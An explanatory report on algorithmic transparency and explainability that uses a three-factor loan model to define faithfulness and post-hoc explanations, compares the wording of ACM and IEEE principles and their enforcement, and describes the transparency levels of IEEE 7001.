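# Algorithmic transparency and explainability: what engineering bodies committed to and what engineers can deliver

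## Automated decisions and why they are hard to explain

Algorithmic transparency means giving people with a stake in an automated system the information they need about it. Explainability, one part of transparency, is the degree to which a given audience can understand why a system behaved as it did. Both became practical concerns once banks, employers, hospitals and courts began to let software make or recommend decisions about people, often with little human review. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) hold that such decisions should be open to inspection and explanation. This is fairly easy to achieve for much software, but harder for models that learn their rules from data.

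### Written rules and trained models

A conventional program is a list of steps that somebody wrote. Suppose a bank's programmer writes a rule that declines any applicant who owes more than a year's income and has missed a payment since January. When the program declines someone, another programmer can find the line that caused it and read it. A large program may have thousands of such lines, some of them wrong, but somebody wrote each one for a reason.

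In machine learning, developers instead choose a general form for the model, such as a neural network, with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, that determine its behaviour (in a neural network, most of these are "weights"). They then supply examples with known outcomes, such as old loans and whether each borrower repaid. A training procedure compares the model's predictions with these outcomes, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many thousands of times. The result is a file of numbers that may predict better than any rule a person could have written, but no person chose those numbers and no entry in the file corresponds to a rule such as "missed payments matter".

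Reading the file does not help much. Each unit in the network takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer, applies a simple function to it (turning negative sums into zero, for instance) and passes the result on. Anyone with a calculator can check one of these steps, but the output depends on all of them together, and the same weight can push the prediction up for one applicant and down for another, depending on the other inputs. Knowing that weight 48,213 is −0.07 is therefore useless to someone asking why the bank refused a particular loan. The draft ISO/IEC specification *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025) makes the same point, that access to a model is not enough because a structure of millions of parameters is not usually intelligible.

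Neural networks are hard to explain more because they are trained than because they are networks. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts set every connection of their early networks by hand, and according to *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (2026), people could understand how those networks worked. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI language model, write the weights of a small network that plays the video game Breakout, with no training at all. Astra's design used 815 of the 20,486 weights and left the rest at zero. Two AI models then translated the weights back into ordinary program code without running the network, and the code chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. The network's plan is easy to state: two units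 track which way the ball is moving, four predict where it will land, and the next layer moves the paddle there. A network trained in the usual way uses nearly all of its weights, most of them tiny, and has no such plan laid out in it.

Astra had much more difficulty with trained networks. Goworek and colleagues trained small networks, with about 17,000 weights each, on games that included a version of Whac-A-Mole, and asked Astra to describe each game from the weights alone. Astra found the nine holes and named the game, but it wrongly concluded that the player catches a mole by stepping on it. The player actually has to choose the action that normally means "do nothing". A person looking at a simple heatmap of the first layer can also see the holes, but neither the person nor Astra could tell from the weights how the network responds to them.

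Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, found something similar with a different model, Claude Opus 5.5, and image classifiers of about 125,000 parameters. Claude did accurate arithmetic on the first and last layers but seems to have filled in the middle from its memory of well-known datasets. It mistook a network that sorts satellite photographs with 99.57% accuracy for one that recognises animals. Both studies are small and rest on few runs, and later models may well do better, since those of late 2025 could barely read weights at all, according to Goworek and colleagues. Still, the best available models could not explain the networks' decisions from their weights, even though these networks were far smaller than the one in the standards bodies' example, which has millions of parameters.

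How hard a model's decisions are to explain depends partly on choices made before training. OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025) describes language models trained with the vast majority of their weights kept at zero. The smallest part of such a model that can do a given task is roughly 16 times smaller than the corresponding part of an ordinary model that performs equally well, so a person has much less to trace.

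*How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes "prediction opacity", not knowing which real-world patterns the finished model encodes, from "learning opacity", not knowing how training arrived at them. A designer can have full access to the training process and know every step of it without understanding why it produced this model rather than another. Someone who was refused a loan will mostly care about prediction opacity, but the engineer who has to fix the model has to deal with both.

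An interpretable model is simple enough that a person can follow how it gets from input to output. An opaque model is one that a person cannot follow even with full access to it. People often call an opaque model a black box, but they also use that term for a model whose owner won't let them see it.

### A loan decided from three facts

An invented example makes the remaining terms easier to define. A lender uses a model to predict the chance that a borrower will default (fail to repay). The model takes three yes/no facts: high debt (A), a recent missed payment (B) and short employment (C). The lender declines anyone whose predicted chance of default is above 20%.

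| Facts true of the applicant | Predicted chance of default | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | Approve |
| A: high debt | 10% | Approve |
| B: recent missed payment | 15% | Approve |
| C: short employment | 10% | Approve |
| A and B | 40% | Decline |
| A and C | 15% | Approve |
| B and C | 20% | Approve |
| A, B and C | 45% | Decline |

The applicant has all three, so the prediction is 45% and the lender declines.

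In this toy model, short employment always adds 5 percentage points, but the effect of high debt depends on payment history. High debt adds 5 points for someone with a clean payment record and 25 for someone who has recently missed a payment. So "how much did my debt count against me?" has no single obvious answer, even though the entire model fits on a few lines and is fully visible.

A table of a model's decisions for every combination of inputs doubles in length with each yes/no fact added. Twenty facts need 1,048,576 rows and thirty need more than a billion, and inputs like income or an account balance can take far more than two values. Nobody writes out the whole table, because the model computes each row from its parameters when needed, and an engineer sees only the rows she asks for. Lenders have also been adding inputs. *Institutionalizing Explainability in Credit Scoring* (Bauer,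 Franke and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift over the past decade towards detailed behavioural and transaction data, which can help people with little credit history get loans but makes decisions harder to reconstruct in human terms.

The same complication arises in a full-size model. *Machine learning explainability in finance* (Bracke, Datta and colleagues, 2019), a Bank of England working paper, analysed a model that predicts mortgage defaults. The inputs that mattered most included the current interest rate and the size of the loan relative to the property's value, much as economists would expect. But the explanations varied significantly between groups of loans, just as high debt means different things in the second and fifth rows of the table.

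When a model is too large to read, engineers usually rely on a post-hoc explanation, produced by analysing the model after training. Bauer and colleagues report that these are the most widely deployed kind of explanation in modern credit scoring, and warn that they are approximations from an auxiliary procedure, not direct readings of the model's logic. Two types are common. A feature attribution gives each input a number for its share in the output. Here, it would divide among the three facts the 40-point difference between the applicant's 45% and the 5% predicted for someone with none of them. A counterfactual explanation states which changes to the input would have changed the decision. Here, it would state that without the missed payment, the prediction would have been 15% and the lender would have approved the loan.

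Either type of explanation can be wrong about the model. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model did, rather than how plausible it sounds. Suppose the lender writes to the applicant that the reason was short employment. This sounds sensible, and short employment did raise the prediction, but without it the prediction is still 40% and the lender still declines. Anyone can catch this error with eight rows, but with a billion rows the applicant cannot, and the lender may not notice either.

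### Secrecy, cost and privacy

The obstacle described so far is technical. The ACM's *Statement on Principles for Responsible Algorithmic Systems* (Baeza-Yates and Matthews, 2022) treats this as one of five sources of opacity. The technical one is that an algorithm "may not lend itself to easy interpretation". The other four have little to do with the model's complexity, and each could hide even the eight-row table above.

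The informational source is that organisations train models on data about people without their knowledge or explicit consent. A borrower who doesn't know that the lender has her payment history cannot ask whether it is correct. The economic source is that keeping records, preparing explanations and paying staff to answer questions may cost more than the lender is willing to spend. The competitive source covers trade secrets and gaming, where people change their behaviour to get past the model without becoming less risky. If the lender published how many days make a missed payment "recent", some applicants would delay applying until theirs no longer counted.

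The social source is privacy, since revealing a system's inputs may expose personal facts about the people in its data. Bauer and colleagues point out that a meaningful explanation of a credit decision can require access to training or reference data about other borrowers, and data protection law may restrict using their records to give the applicant an explanation.

The *Statement on Algorithmic Transparency and Accountability* (2017), from the ACM's US policy council (USACM), listed only technical, economic and social factors, and counted the loss of trade secrets as a cost of transparency. The 2022 version listed competition separately and added informational factors. Separating cost from secrecy helps anyone who has to judge an excuse for not explaining a decision, because better tools can lower the cost of an explanation but can't remove a company's reluctance to let rivals see its model.

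Secrecy and technical opacity therefore need different remedies. Handing over the file ends the secrecy but doesn't make the system easier to understand. ISO/IEC calls a system a "closed box" if outsiders can obtain only its outputs, and an "opaque box" if it is not intelligible in itself. The loan table would be a closed box if the lender locked it in a safe, but it would still be perfectly interpretable. A large neural network is an opaque box even if anyone can download it. An engineer can address technical opacity by choosing a different model or a better method of explanation, but ending secrecy usually requires a contract, a budget or a law.

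Sometimes the lender itself is an outsider to the model it uses. The organisation that builds a system is its provider, and the one that uses it to make decisions is its deployer. A lender that trains its own model is both, but one that buys a model may have to explain decisions whose basis belongs to another company. Bought models are common. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) takes its figure from a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms in Britain. *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags* (Finextra, 2024) reports that in an earlier survey of 118 firms by the same two bodies, nearly half of those using AI said they had only a "partial understanding" of it.

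### Who asks, and what they ask

Every explanation has an audience. ISO/IEC lists ten kinds of stakeholder, from data providers to auditors. For the declined loan, five audiences with different questions cover most of what people are likely to ask.

The deployer, here the lender, asks whether it can rely on the 45%. Borrowers with high debt and a recent missed payment may really default that much more often than those with only one of the two, or the jump may reflect a coincidence in the old loan records. If it is a coincidence, the lender is turning away applicants who would have repaid.

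A regulator cares less about this applicant than about whether the model and the 20% cut-off together treat any group of applicants unlawfully. Age is not an input to the model, but young people tend to have shorter employment, so input C could act as a proxy for age. Bauer and colleagues note that individual refusal notices cannot give supervisors this wider view, because discrimination can enter through such proxies and through interactions between inputs. The notices might not reveal it even if every one were accurate.

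An accident investigator examines a decision after something has gone wrong. The term comes from aviation and other industries where failures kill people, but the role also applies to automated decisions. Suppose the payment recorded as missed had in fact been made, but a clerk had entered it against the wrong account. The investigator asks what data the system received that day, which version of the model ran, what it returned and whether anyone checked the result. Without records from the time, even the best explanation method can describe only the current model.

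A court asks whether the decision was lawful, who answers for it, and whether the lender gave its real reasons, so the faithfulness of the explanation becomes a matter of evidence. Bauer and colleagues find that courts are increasingly unwilling to let trade secrecy override a person's right to information, but are often poorly equipped to decide what counts as an intelligible explanation of an opaque model.

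The last person to consider is the affected person, who is the subject of the decision and may never have used the system. The applicant wants to know why the lender said no, whether the facts were right, and what would change the answer. In this case, the table clearly shows what would change it. Paying down the debt would lower the prediction to 20%, just inside the limit, and the loan would be approved. Staying longer in the same job would lower it only to 40%, so an applicant told to do that would wait, apply again and be refused again.

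## What the computing and engineering associations promised

Most guidelines for artificial intelligence call for transparency. *The Global Landscape of AI Ethics Guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) reviewed 84 sets of guidelines from companies, governments and professional bodies, and found transparency in 73 of them. No principle appeared in all 84. The word is used so widely that it commits an organisation to very little by itself. Anyone who has to meet such a commitment, or judge whether someone else has met it, needs to check whether the text requires an explanation or only encourages one, and whether it specifies who has to give it.

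### The ACM's texts, 2017 to 2023

The ACM's US policy council issued seven principles in January 2017. Its European counterpart endorsed them, and the two councils reissued them as a joint statement on 25 May. ACM SIGAI's *Algorithmic Transparency and Accountability* (2017), a post by the association's special interest group on AI, reprints all seven: awareness, access and redress, accountability, explanation, data provenance, auditability, and validation and testing.

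Most of the principles use "should". For example, builders should keep a description of how they collected the training data, and models, algorithms, data and decisions "should be recorded" so that they can be audited if someone suspects harm. The two things an outsider would most like to see, explanations and the results of tests for discrimination, are optional. Institutions that use algorithms to make decisions "are encouraged to produce explanations" of the procedure and of specific decisions, and the councils used the same verb for publishing the test results.

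The two councils later restated the explanation principle in much stronger terms in an article for Communications of the ACM, the association's magazine. They wrote that the logic of an algorithm, "no matter how complex, must be communicable in human terms". The principle itself contains no such "must", so it is the text to quote for the ACM's commitment.

The association also has a Code of Ethics, which the ACM Council updated in June 2018 for the first time since 1992. ACM (2018) asks computing professionals to disclose fully a system's relevant capabilities, limitations and potential problems "to the appropriate parties", without specifying who those are. The code contains no duty to explain an individual decision. The closest provision, under fairness, is that even careful decision processes need "some avenue for redress of grievances". The code is stricter about risk. If nobody can reliably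 predict a system's future risks, its makers must reassess them frequently, "or it should not be deployed". ACM also asks professionals to protect trade secrets, except where the secret is evidence that someone has broken the law, an organisation's rules or the code. An engineer whose employer won't explain a model therefore has conflicting duties of disclosure and confidentiality.

In October 2022, ACM's US and European policy committees replaced the seven principles with nine (ACM, 2022). Baeza-Yates and Matthews were the lead authors. The request for explanations is now addressed to a system's "managers", who are still only "encouraged" to provide them. The drafters use "interpretability" for information about the procedures an algorithm follows and "explainability" for information about its specific decisions, a narrower meaning than in this report.

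The text around that request became considerably firmer. Under the 2022 text, managers should keep records good enough for someone to replicate a result as well as audit it. Developers should make it easier for third parties to test their systems, for instance by giving them access and dropping contract terms that discourage publication. In 2017 the councils accepted trade secrets as a reason to allow only qualified people access. The 2022 text does too, but adds that secrecy should not be an excuse for limiting third-party scrutiny. It also recommends tiers, with more transparency for systems that have more impact, and lists credit, hiring and housing among the high-impact uses, so the lender in the loan example would be in the tier where the ACM expects the most transparency.

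The ACM's latest set of principles, from June 2023, covers generative AI, systems that produce content such as text, images and code. ACM SIGAI's *GenAI* (2023) describes four new principles, on limits of use, ownership, control of personal data and the correction of errors. The principle on limits of use says that providers should assess risks and consider a scale of risk levels that goes up to "unacceptable", according to the law firm Baker Botts' *Computer Scientists Release Guidelines for Developing and Using Generative AI*. Four more principles, including transparency and auditability, are adapted from 2022 versions. The committees reaffirmed the remaining five unchanged, including explainability. The ACM thus makes the same request of chatbot makers that it made of managers with loan and hiring models in mind.

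### IEEE's three versions

IEEE's best-known text on the subject is *Ethically Aligned Design*, a set of recommendations that volunteer experts from inside and outside the association drafted through the IEEE Global Initiative. It went through three versions, and the wording on transparency became firmer each time.

In the first version of *Ethically Aligned Design* (2016), a draft for public comment, the IEEE Global Initiative asked how to make algorithmic systems transparent. It defined a transparent system as one that lets people discover "how and why the system made a particular decision". The *Executive Summary* of the second version (2017) replaced the question with an instruction, "Ensure they operate in a transparent manner", but did not specify who has to do so. It also called for courts and lawyers to have reasonable access to the data behind government systems, and for overseers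 to be able to see a system's logic and rules "if possible".

The first full edition of the IEEE Global Initiative's *Ethically Aligned Design*, published in 2019, no longer included the qualifier. Under Principle 5, the basis of a decision "should always be discoverable". Principle 6, on accountability, is stronger because it uses "shall", which standards writers reserve for requirements, instead of "should".

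| Text | Who has to act | Wording on explanation |
|---|---|---|
| ACM principles, 2017 | Systems and institutions | "are encouraged to produce explanations" |
| ACM Code of Ethics, 2018 | Computing professionals | "should be transparent"; no mention of single decisions |
| ACM principles, 2022 | Managers | "are encouraged to produce information" |
| *Ethically Aligned Design*, 2016 | Nobody named | "How can we ensure that AI/AS are transparent?" |
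| *Ethically Aligned Design*, 2017 | Nobody named | "Ensure they operate in a transparent manner" |
| *Ethically Aligned Design*, 2019, Principle 5 | Nobody named | "should always be discoverable" |
| *Ethically Aligned Design*, 2019, Principle 6 | Nobody named | "shall be created and operated to provide an unambiguous rationale" |

### What "always discoverable" would take

Whether an engineer can keep the promise in Principle 5 depends on what "discoverable" means. Suppose the lender stores the applicant's three facts, the version of the model and the resulting 45%. Anyone with access can then run the model again and get the same answer. If the model is the eight-row table, an investigator can also read the other rows and discover the basis of the decision. Rerunning a large neural network reproduces the decision but does not explain it.

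The drafters acknowledged that when a system works in a "non-deterministic manner" (so that the same input need not give the same result), its task "may defy simple explanation", and that transparency may take a significant portion of the resources for developing a system. They also expected different people to get different forms of transparency, such as a "why-did-you-do-that button" for the owner of a household robot and, for accident investigators, a secure store of sensor readings and internal states, like an aircraft's flight recorder. Engineers can build the recorder for almost any system, but the button is much harder, at least if its answers have to be true. Engineers therefore often can't keep the promise in Principle 5 if it requires reasons that a person could follow, rather than just records.

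Principle 6 is harder to defend. In the loan example, the lender would have approved the applicant if either the debt or the missed payment alone had been absent, so neither is *the* reason for the refusal. Even this tiny model's decision has no single "unambiguous rationale", and the same will be true of more complicated models.

The two associations also disagree about what follows when an explanation isn't available. The IEEE Global Initiative says accountability is "not possible without transparency". The ACM says organisations should be accountable for what their algorithms decide, "even if it is not feasible to explain in detail" how the algorithms got there. The two positions are closer if transparency means keeping records, because the IEEE was largely concerned with dividing blame among designers, manufacturers and operators, and good records help with that. But if accountability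 depended on explaining the model, a company could escape it by choosing a model that nobody can explain. The ACM's position avoids this problem, and it is the better one for the person whose application the lender declined.

### What the ACM concedes

The ACM's drafters concede that some decisions can't be explained in detail, but they don't accept this as an excuse. The 2017 magazine article describes the accountability principle as rejecting the habit of blaming the computer. Some remedies don't require an explanation of the model. In *Patterns and Anti-Patterns, Principles and Pitfalls*, an article on the 2017 principles, Jeanna Matthews gives the example of E-Verify, a US system that uses no AI and checks whether employees may legally work in the country. Between 2006 and 2016, legal workers lost roughly 130,000 jobs because of its errors, which delayed 580,000 more. Many of these errors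 happened because employers gave people no chance to challenge or correct their records. Letting those workers see and correct their data would have helped a great deal.

A second concession concerns the explanations that organisations do provide. Baeza-Yates and Matthews distinguish explanations from "after-the-fact rationalizations" that don't reflect the evidence or the process behind the decision. In the loan example, the letter giving short employment as the reason would be such a rationalisation. A post-hoc explanation also comes after the fact, but it isn't a rationalisation if it faithfully reflects how the decision was made. An engineer who relies on post-hoc methods therefore needs evidence that the explanations are faithful, and the ACM offers no method for getting it.

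They also warn that in some contexts a wrong explanation "may be even worse than no explanation". In their medical example, one symptom may point to many possible illnesses, so a system that names the wrong one could mislead a doctor who would otherwise have kept looking. Similarly, a loan applicant who believes the letter about short employment will wait needlessly, but might have asked for the reason if the letter had given none.

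These concessions are a reasonable defence of the ACM's choice to encourage explanations rather than require them. A rule that required an explanation for every decision, without checking its accuracy, would reward the organisations that wrote the most plausible ones. But the ACM could have left explanations optional and required any that were given to be accurate. It wrote only that it is "important to distinguish" accurate explanations from inaccurate ones. It also wrote that in many cases there is no trade-off between explainability and accuracy, and that a more explainable system may be preferable where the impact is high. Where there is no trade-off, the difficulty of explaining an opaque model doesn't justify making explanations optional, because the organisation could have used a model that people can understand.

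### Who has to comply

None of these principles binds anyone. The 2016 version of *Ethically Aligned Design* carries the notice "NOT AN IEEE STANDARD". The 2019 edition gives its authors' views, which "do not necessarily reflect the official policy or position" of IEEE. ACM's councils are in a similar position. ACM's press release for the seven principles, *Influential Computing Researchers and Practitioners Announce Steps to Prevent Algorithmic Bias* (2017), notes that the US council's statements represent the council and not necessarily the association. A company that advertises compliance with "IEEE principles" or "ACM principles" is citing the work of committees.

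The associations' codes of ethics bind only their members. The ACM addresses its code to every computing professional but requires a commitment only from those who join, and people can write software without joining. The IEEE Code of Ethics also binds only members, who promise to help the public understand what new technologies, including intelligent systems, can do and to be honest in their claims. Neither code has a clause about explaining automated decisions.

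A lender cannot be a member in this sense, and its engineers may have little say. *Ethics in the Software Development Process* (2020) argues that many ethical questions, such as whether to build a given tool at all, are for the business to decide, not the development team. The choice between a readable model and an opaque one is often such a question, as is whether to spend money on answering applicants. An ACM member who argues for a readable model and for that spending, but is overruled, has arguably kept the code even though the applicant still has no explanation.

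The ACM enforces its code of ethics through complaints. Under the procedure in place in August 2022, a complaint should identify the provision that a member allegedly broke, and should normally arrive within 180 days of the violation. The chair of the ethics committee decides whether to pursue it. A preliminary inquiry follows, which the ACM tries to finish in six months. If the chair finds a violation and the member contests the remedy, the ACM Council or a panel of three of its members hears the case. The Council can act only if three-quarters of all its members agree. Penalties range from a letter of admonishment, through bans from conferences and journals, to expulsion. Appeals went to the ACM's president at the time, but now go to an Appeals Committee.

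This procedure works better for misconduct at a conference than for a faulty credit model. A lender may use a model for years before anyone notices a problem, and a complaint made after the 180 days needs the chair's permission. The association may also decline a complaint if another organisation has a more substantial interest in the matter, or if the matter is the subject of a lawsuit or government investigation. Both conditions would probably apply to a serious dispute over unexplained loan refusals.

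The ACM received only 5 to 10 complaints a year under its code, according to a 2023 article in Communications of the ACM, and 2 to 5 of them were within the code's scope and had enough evidence to investigate. Its publications board received about 100 a year, mostly from academic publishing, and could act on about 35. Proceedings are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether any complaint has ever concerned an unexplained decision. Even a successful complaint would not help the applicant, because the ACM deals with violations of its policies and does not redress harm to individuals.

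IEEE can likewise censure, suspend or expel a member who breaks its code. The Australian Computer Society (ACS) has a comparable system. According to its *Professional Ethics, Conduct and Complaints*, anyone can lodge a written complaint against a member, with evidence, and a disciplinary committee can impose sanctions if the complaint has substance. Like IEEE's process, this one applies to individual members, not to the organisation that made the decision.

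### Whether reading a code changes decisions

A code of ethics could work with hardly any enforcement if reading it changed engineers' decisions. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested this on 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. According to NSPE, a US society of professional engineers, some participants used the ACM code to help them decide and a control group did not. All participants responded to 11 short scenarios about ethical problems in software work. The two groups' answers did not differ significantly. Murphy-Hill told NC State (2018), the authors' university, that keeping an up-to-date code was admirable, but that the team could find no effect on developers' decisions.

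The experiment measured what people wrote about imaginary cases after a single exposure to the code. Years of teaching, or an employer building the code into its procedures, might have more effect. With 168 participants, the study could also have missed a small effect. Still, the result suggests that publishing a code and asking people to read it will not change much. The prospects for explanation are worse, because the ACM's code includes no duty to explain a decision, so even perfect compliance would not produce an explanation.

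It Will Never Work in Theory (2022), a site that summarises software research for practitioners, reports that in the same data, participants who knew of a news story about an unethical practice were less likely to say they would engage in it themselves. This hints that such stories might work better, but the sample was very small, so it is more a suggestion for another experiment than a finding.

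Later work mostly agrees with McNamara and colleagues. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) cites several studies to support the view that guidelines alone do not affect professionals' decisions. In one study it describes, developers sometimes voiced ethical concerns but had no clear way to address them in the product. *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025) likewise reports that ethical frameworks often lack guidance that practitioners can act on, and that this leaves room for "ethics-washing", the use of ethical language to deflect criticism without changing anything.

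The associations saw this danger early. The preamble to the *Software Engineering Code of Ethics and Professional Practice*, a joint code of the ACM and the IEEE Computer Society, warns that without details, aspirations "can become high sounding but empty". Principle 5 can be criticized on the same grounds until someone specifies which records a system must keep, who may see them and in what form.

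### From principles to laws and standards

The associations can reply that they never expected principles to work alone. In their 2017 magazine article, the ACM's policy councils wrote that an industry can regulate itself only once it agrees on standards, and they offered their principles as a contribution to those standards. Lawmakers who preferred to regulate could also use the principles, just as privacy laws around the world had drawn on the Code of Fair Information Practices, a short list from the 1970s. The IEEE drafters of 2016 hoped that their principles would "underpin and scaffold future norms and standards". Matthews describes the ACM's principles as a means of oversight that lets others inspect a system and compare it with whatever ethical standard they choose.

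This is only partly convincing as an account of where laws come from. American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, and the European Union adopted its General Data Protection Regulation, with rules on automated decisions, in April 2016, eight months before the first version of *Ethically Aligned Design*. The principles can't have started either of these, though they may have influenced what came later. The IEEE Global Initiative points out that the European Commission's expert group on AI named *Ethically Aligned Design* as a major source of inspiration for its draft ethics guidelines. This is reasonable evidence of influence, although those guidelines were also voluntary. The ACM submitted its seven principles to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology when the institute asked for comments on a framework for managing AI risk, but the submission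 doesn't show that anyone took the association's advice.

The ACM's confidence in self-regulation seems to have faded. In 2017 its councils called self-regulation "one model for moving forward". Five years later, Baeza-Yates and Matthews wrote that it is difficult to expect market forces to make companies weigh risks to society against their own interests. They asked for public policies that require, "or at least encourage", impact assessments and levels of explainability for different classes of system. A 2024 survey of British financial firms gives some support to their doubts. More than seven years after the first principles were published, many of the firms only partly understood the AI they used. Publishing the principles had clearly not solved the problem, though the survey can't show that the principles failed, because the firms weren't asked whether they had heard of them.

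The record on standards is better. Since 2016, the text of Principle 5 had included one recommendation, to write standards with "measurable, testable levels of transparency" so that assessors could objectively determine how far a system complies. IEEE had already approved a project to write one by the time the first version appeared, and by 2019 *Ethically Aligned Design* had inspired fourteen standards projects and a certification programme. The transparency project became IEEE 7001, which an organisation can name in a contract and an assessor can check, neither of which is possible with the phrase "always discoverable".

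## IEEE 7001: setting a transparency level for each audience

IEEE approved a project to write a transparency standard in December 2016 and approved the finished text five years later. It published the standard in March 2022 as IEEE 7001-2021 and offers it free through its GET programme (IEEE, 2022). *IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems* (Winfield, Watson and colleagues, 2022) runs to 52 pages. Its purpose clause quotes Principle 5, but the standard also sets requirements for the people who specify, design, build, operate and maintain a system. An assessor can judge each requirement as either met or not met.

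The standard defines an autonomous system as one that can make decisions itself in response to some input, with varying degrees of human involvement. This includes care robots, driverless cars, chatbots and software that recommends loans. One of IEEE's examples of harm is a credit-scoring system whose incorrect recommendation leads to a person's loan application being rejected. The standard applies whether a person wrote the system's rules or a training procedure produced them, so it covers both the eight-row loan table and a neural network.

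### What counts as transparency

*IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft standard. Alan Winfield, the roboticist who chaired the working group, wrote the paper with twelve co-authors, and it presents their own views, not IEEE's. According to the paper, the draft defines transparency as the transfer of information from a system or its designers to a stakeholder. The information must be honest ("truthful" in later wording), relevant to the causes of some action or decision, and understandable to the stakeholder.

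Each condition rules out some disclosures. A letter that gives short employment as the reason for a refusal isn't honest if the lender would have declined the applicant even with a longer employment history. A notice that "an automated system assessed your application" is honest but gives no causes. The model's file of weights is honest and contains the causes, but no applicant can understand it. The information may come from the designers, however, so a lender can meet part of the standard with good documents even if the model can't generate explanations.

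In the draft, "explainability" means the part of transparency that is "accessible to non-expert stakeholders". Giving an auditor the source code therefore counts as transparency but not explainability. Many other texts also use "explainability" for experts' understanding, so a contract that cites IEEE 7001 should state which meaning applies.

### Five audiences and six levels

The standard divides stakeholders into five groups. The two non-expert groups are users and the general public (including bystanders). The three expert groups are safety certifiers, incident and accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. Each group has its own scale, from 0 (no transparency) to 5 (the most the working group thought achievable). A system therefore receives one or more levels for each group, and a high level for one group doesn't make up for a low level for another.

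The working group had to decide whether to describe what good systems already did or to ask for more. It did both. Level 1 is what one would expect of a well-designed system in 2021, and the levels above it are progressively more demanding. Winfield and colleagues give abbreviated versions of two of the scales, as they apply to robots:

| Level | End users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
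| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | A manual that sets out how the robot will behave in different circumstances | A device that records the robot's surroundings before and during an accident |
| 2 | The manual as an interactive visualisation or simulation | A dated and timed log of sensor inputs, user commands and the robot's movements |
| 3 | An answer to "why did you just do that?" | A log that follows an existing open or industry standard and includes high-level decisions |
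| 4 | An answer to "what would you do if . . . ?" | The reasons for those decisions, also in the log |
| 5 | Not defined in the July 2021 paper; in the August 2021 draft, a continuous explanation that adapts to the user | Tools that help investigators to visualise the log |

The user levels are meant to help people predict what a system will do as well as review what it did. Someone living with a care robot could ask what it would do if she fell or forgot her medicine. Winfield and colleagues point out that SHRDLU, Terry Winograd's natural-language program, could already answer "why" questions in 1972. But SHRDLU's answers relied on rules Winograd had written, which a trained network doesn't have.

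A designer may provide a higher user level without the lower ones. This matters for the lender because level 4 ("what if") is harder than level 3 ("why") for a robot but easier for a loan model. A robot has to predict its behaviour in a scene that hasn't happened, whereas a clerk can change one fact, run the loan model again and read the new prediction. That prediction is exact even if the model is a neural network that nobody understands. "Why" is harder to answer because the debt and the missed payment caused the refusal together. However, the later wording of level 4 calls for a "brief and immediate explanation" of the system's activity in a given situation, so a strict assessor might want more than a new percentage.

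The investigators' levels are cumulative, so a system can't reach level 4 without meeting level 3. In 2021 this was a problem for robot makers because they had no general standard for robot logs, although carmakers had one for vehicle event recorders. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (2022) proposes an open standard that would help fill the gap, and suggests that the same logs could also be used to answer users' "why" questions.

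Level 4 is harder still because recording a robot's reasons requires access to the inside of its control system, which the manufacturer's programming interface normally doesn't give. Similarly, a lender that rents a model over the internet can log the three facts it sent and the 45% it got back, but the reasons stay with the provider. The working group also discussed whether an explanation is always better than a plain log, since the system's own interpretation of events could introduce bias or error.

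The other three scales deal more with notices and paperwork. For the general public, level 1 requires a system to identify itself as a machine, and higher levels add warnings and information about the data it collects. Safety certifiers start with a technical specification and evidence of how the maker tested the system. At higher levels they may get the source code and everything needed to repeat the tests, including details of where any training data came from. Lawyers and expert witnesses get evidence about the company, such as its quality management, ethical risk assessment and audit trails.

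### Specifying a vacuum cleaner and assessing a toy

Before building a system, an organisation can use a System Transparency Specification to set the levels the system must reach. In a System Transparency Assessment, someone checks which levels an existing system reaches and lists the evidence. Winfield and colleagues illustrate each with an invented product.

The specification is for a robot vacuum cleaner. nextVac, a maker of household models, wants to sell to hospitals and care homes. Its staff first visit such places and talk to healthcare workers, facilities managers and cleaning contractors. They then write the transparency specification, draft an initial product design, and assess the design's ethical risks using the British standard BS 8611. If they find a problem, they revise the design and repeat the process.

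The assessment is for RoboTED, a teddy bear with cameras for eyes, motorised limbs and a chatbot that runs on remote servers. An earlier risk assessment found that a child might become addicted to the toy or believe that it cared for them, and that hackers might gain access to it. It also found that the toy kept no log, which would make an accident almost impossible to investigate. The transparency assessment assumes that the maker has since added a log.

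| Group | nextVac: levels required | RoboTED: levels reached |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 and 2: a manual and an interactive guide | 1 and 2: a manual for parents and a visual guide for parents and children |
| General public | 1 and 2: lights and sounds show what it is doing; public information covers its sensors and stored data | 1: it announces itself as a robot when it wakes |
| Safety certifiers | 3: safety certification, test descriptions and a simulation | 2: a toy safety certificate and test descriptions |
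| Accident investigators | 3: a log that includes high-level decisions | 2: a log |
| Lawyers and expert witnesses | 4: quality certification, risk assessment, ethical governance and full audit trails | 2: a risk assessment |

nextVac also has to explain why it stops where it does. It doesn't require the robot to answer questions, because the machine has only a few behaviours and can indicate them with lights and sounds. It doesn't log reasons either, because the robot has few behaviours and doesn't learn. Winfield and colleagues see value in asking for these justifications, and they are probably the most useful part of the exercise for an outsider, who can dispute a stated reason more easily than a missing feature.

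RoboTED's cameras can record a visiting child, but the toy's transparency level for the general public covers only the announcement that it is a robot. The table shows that the maker doesn't claim to tell visitors what the toy records. It also shows that the toy can't answer "why" questions, which may be deliberate, since some explanations might reveal personal information about the child who owns it.

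### A specification for the loan system

Before the lender can write its own specification, it has to decide which group the declined applicant belongs to. The standard's definition of users includes people who have "only a brief interaction" with a system as well as those who use it every day. An applicant who fills in the lender's web form might just qualify, but one who applies through a broker or talks to a loan officer at a branch never uses the system.

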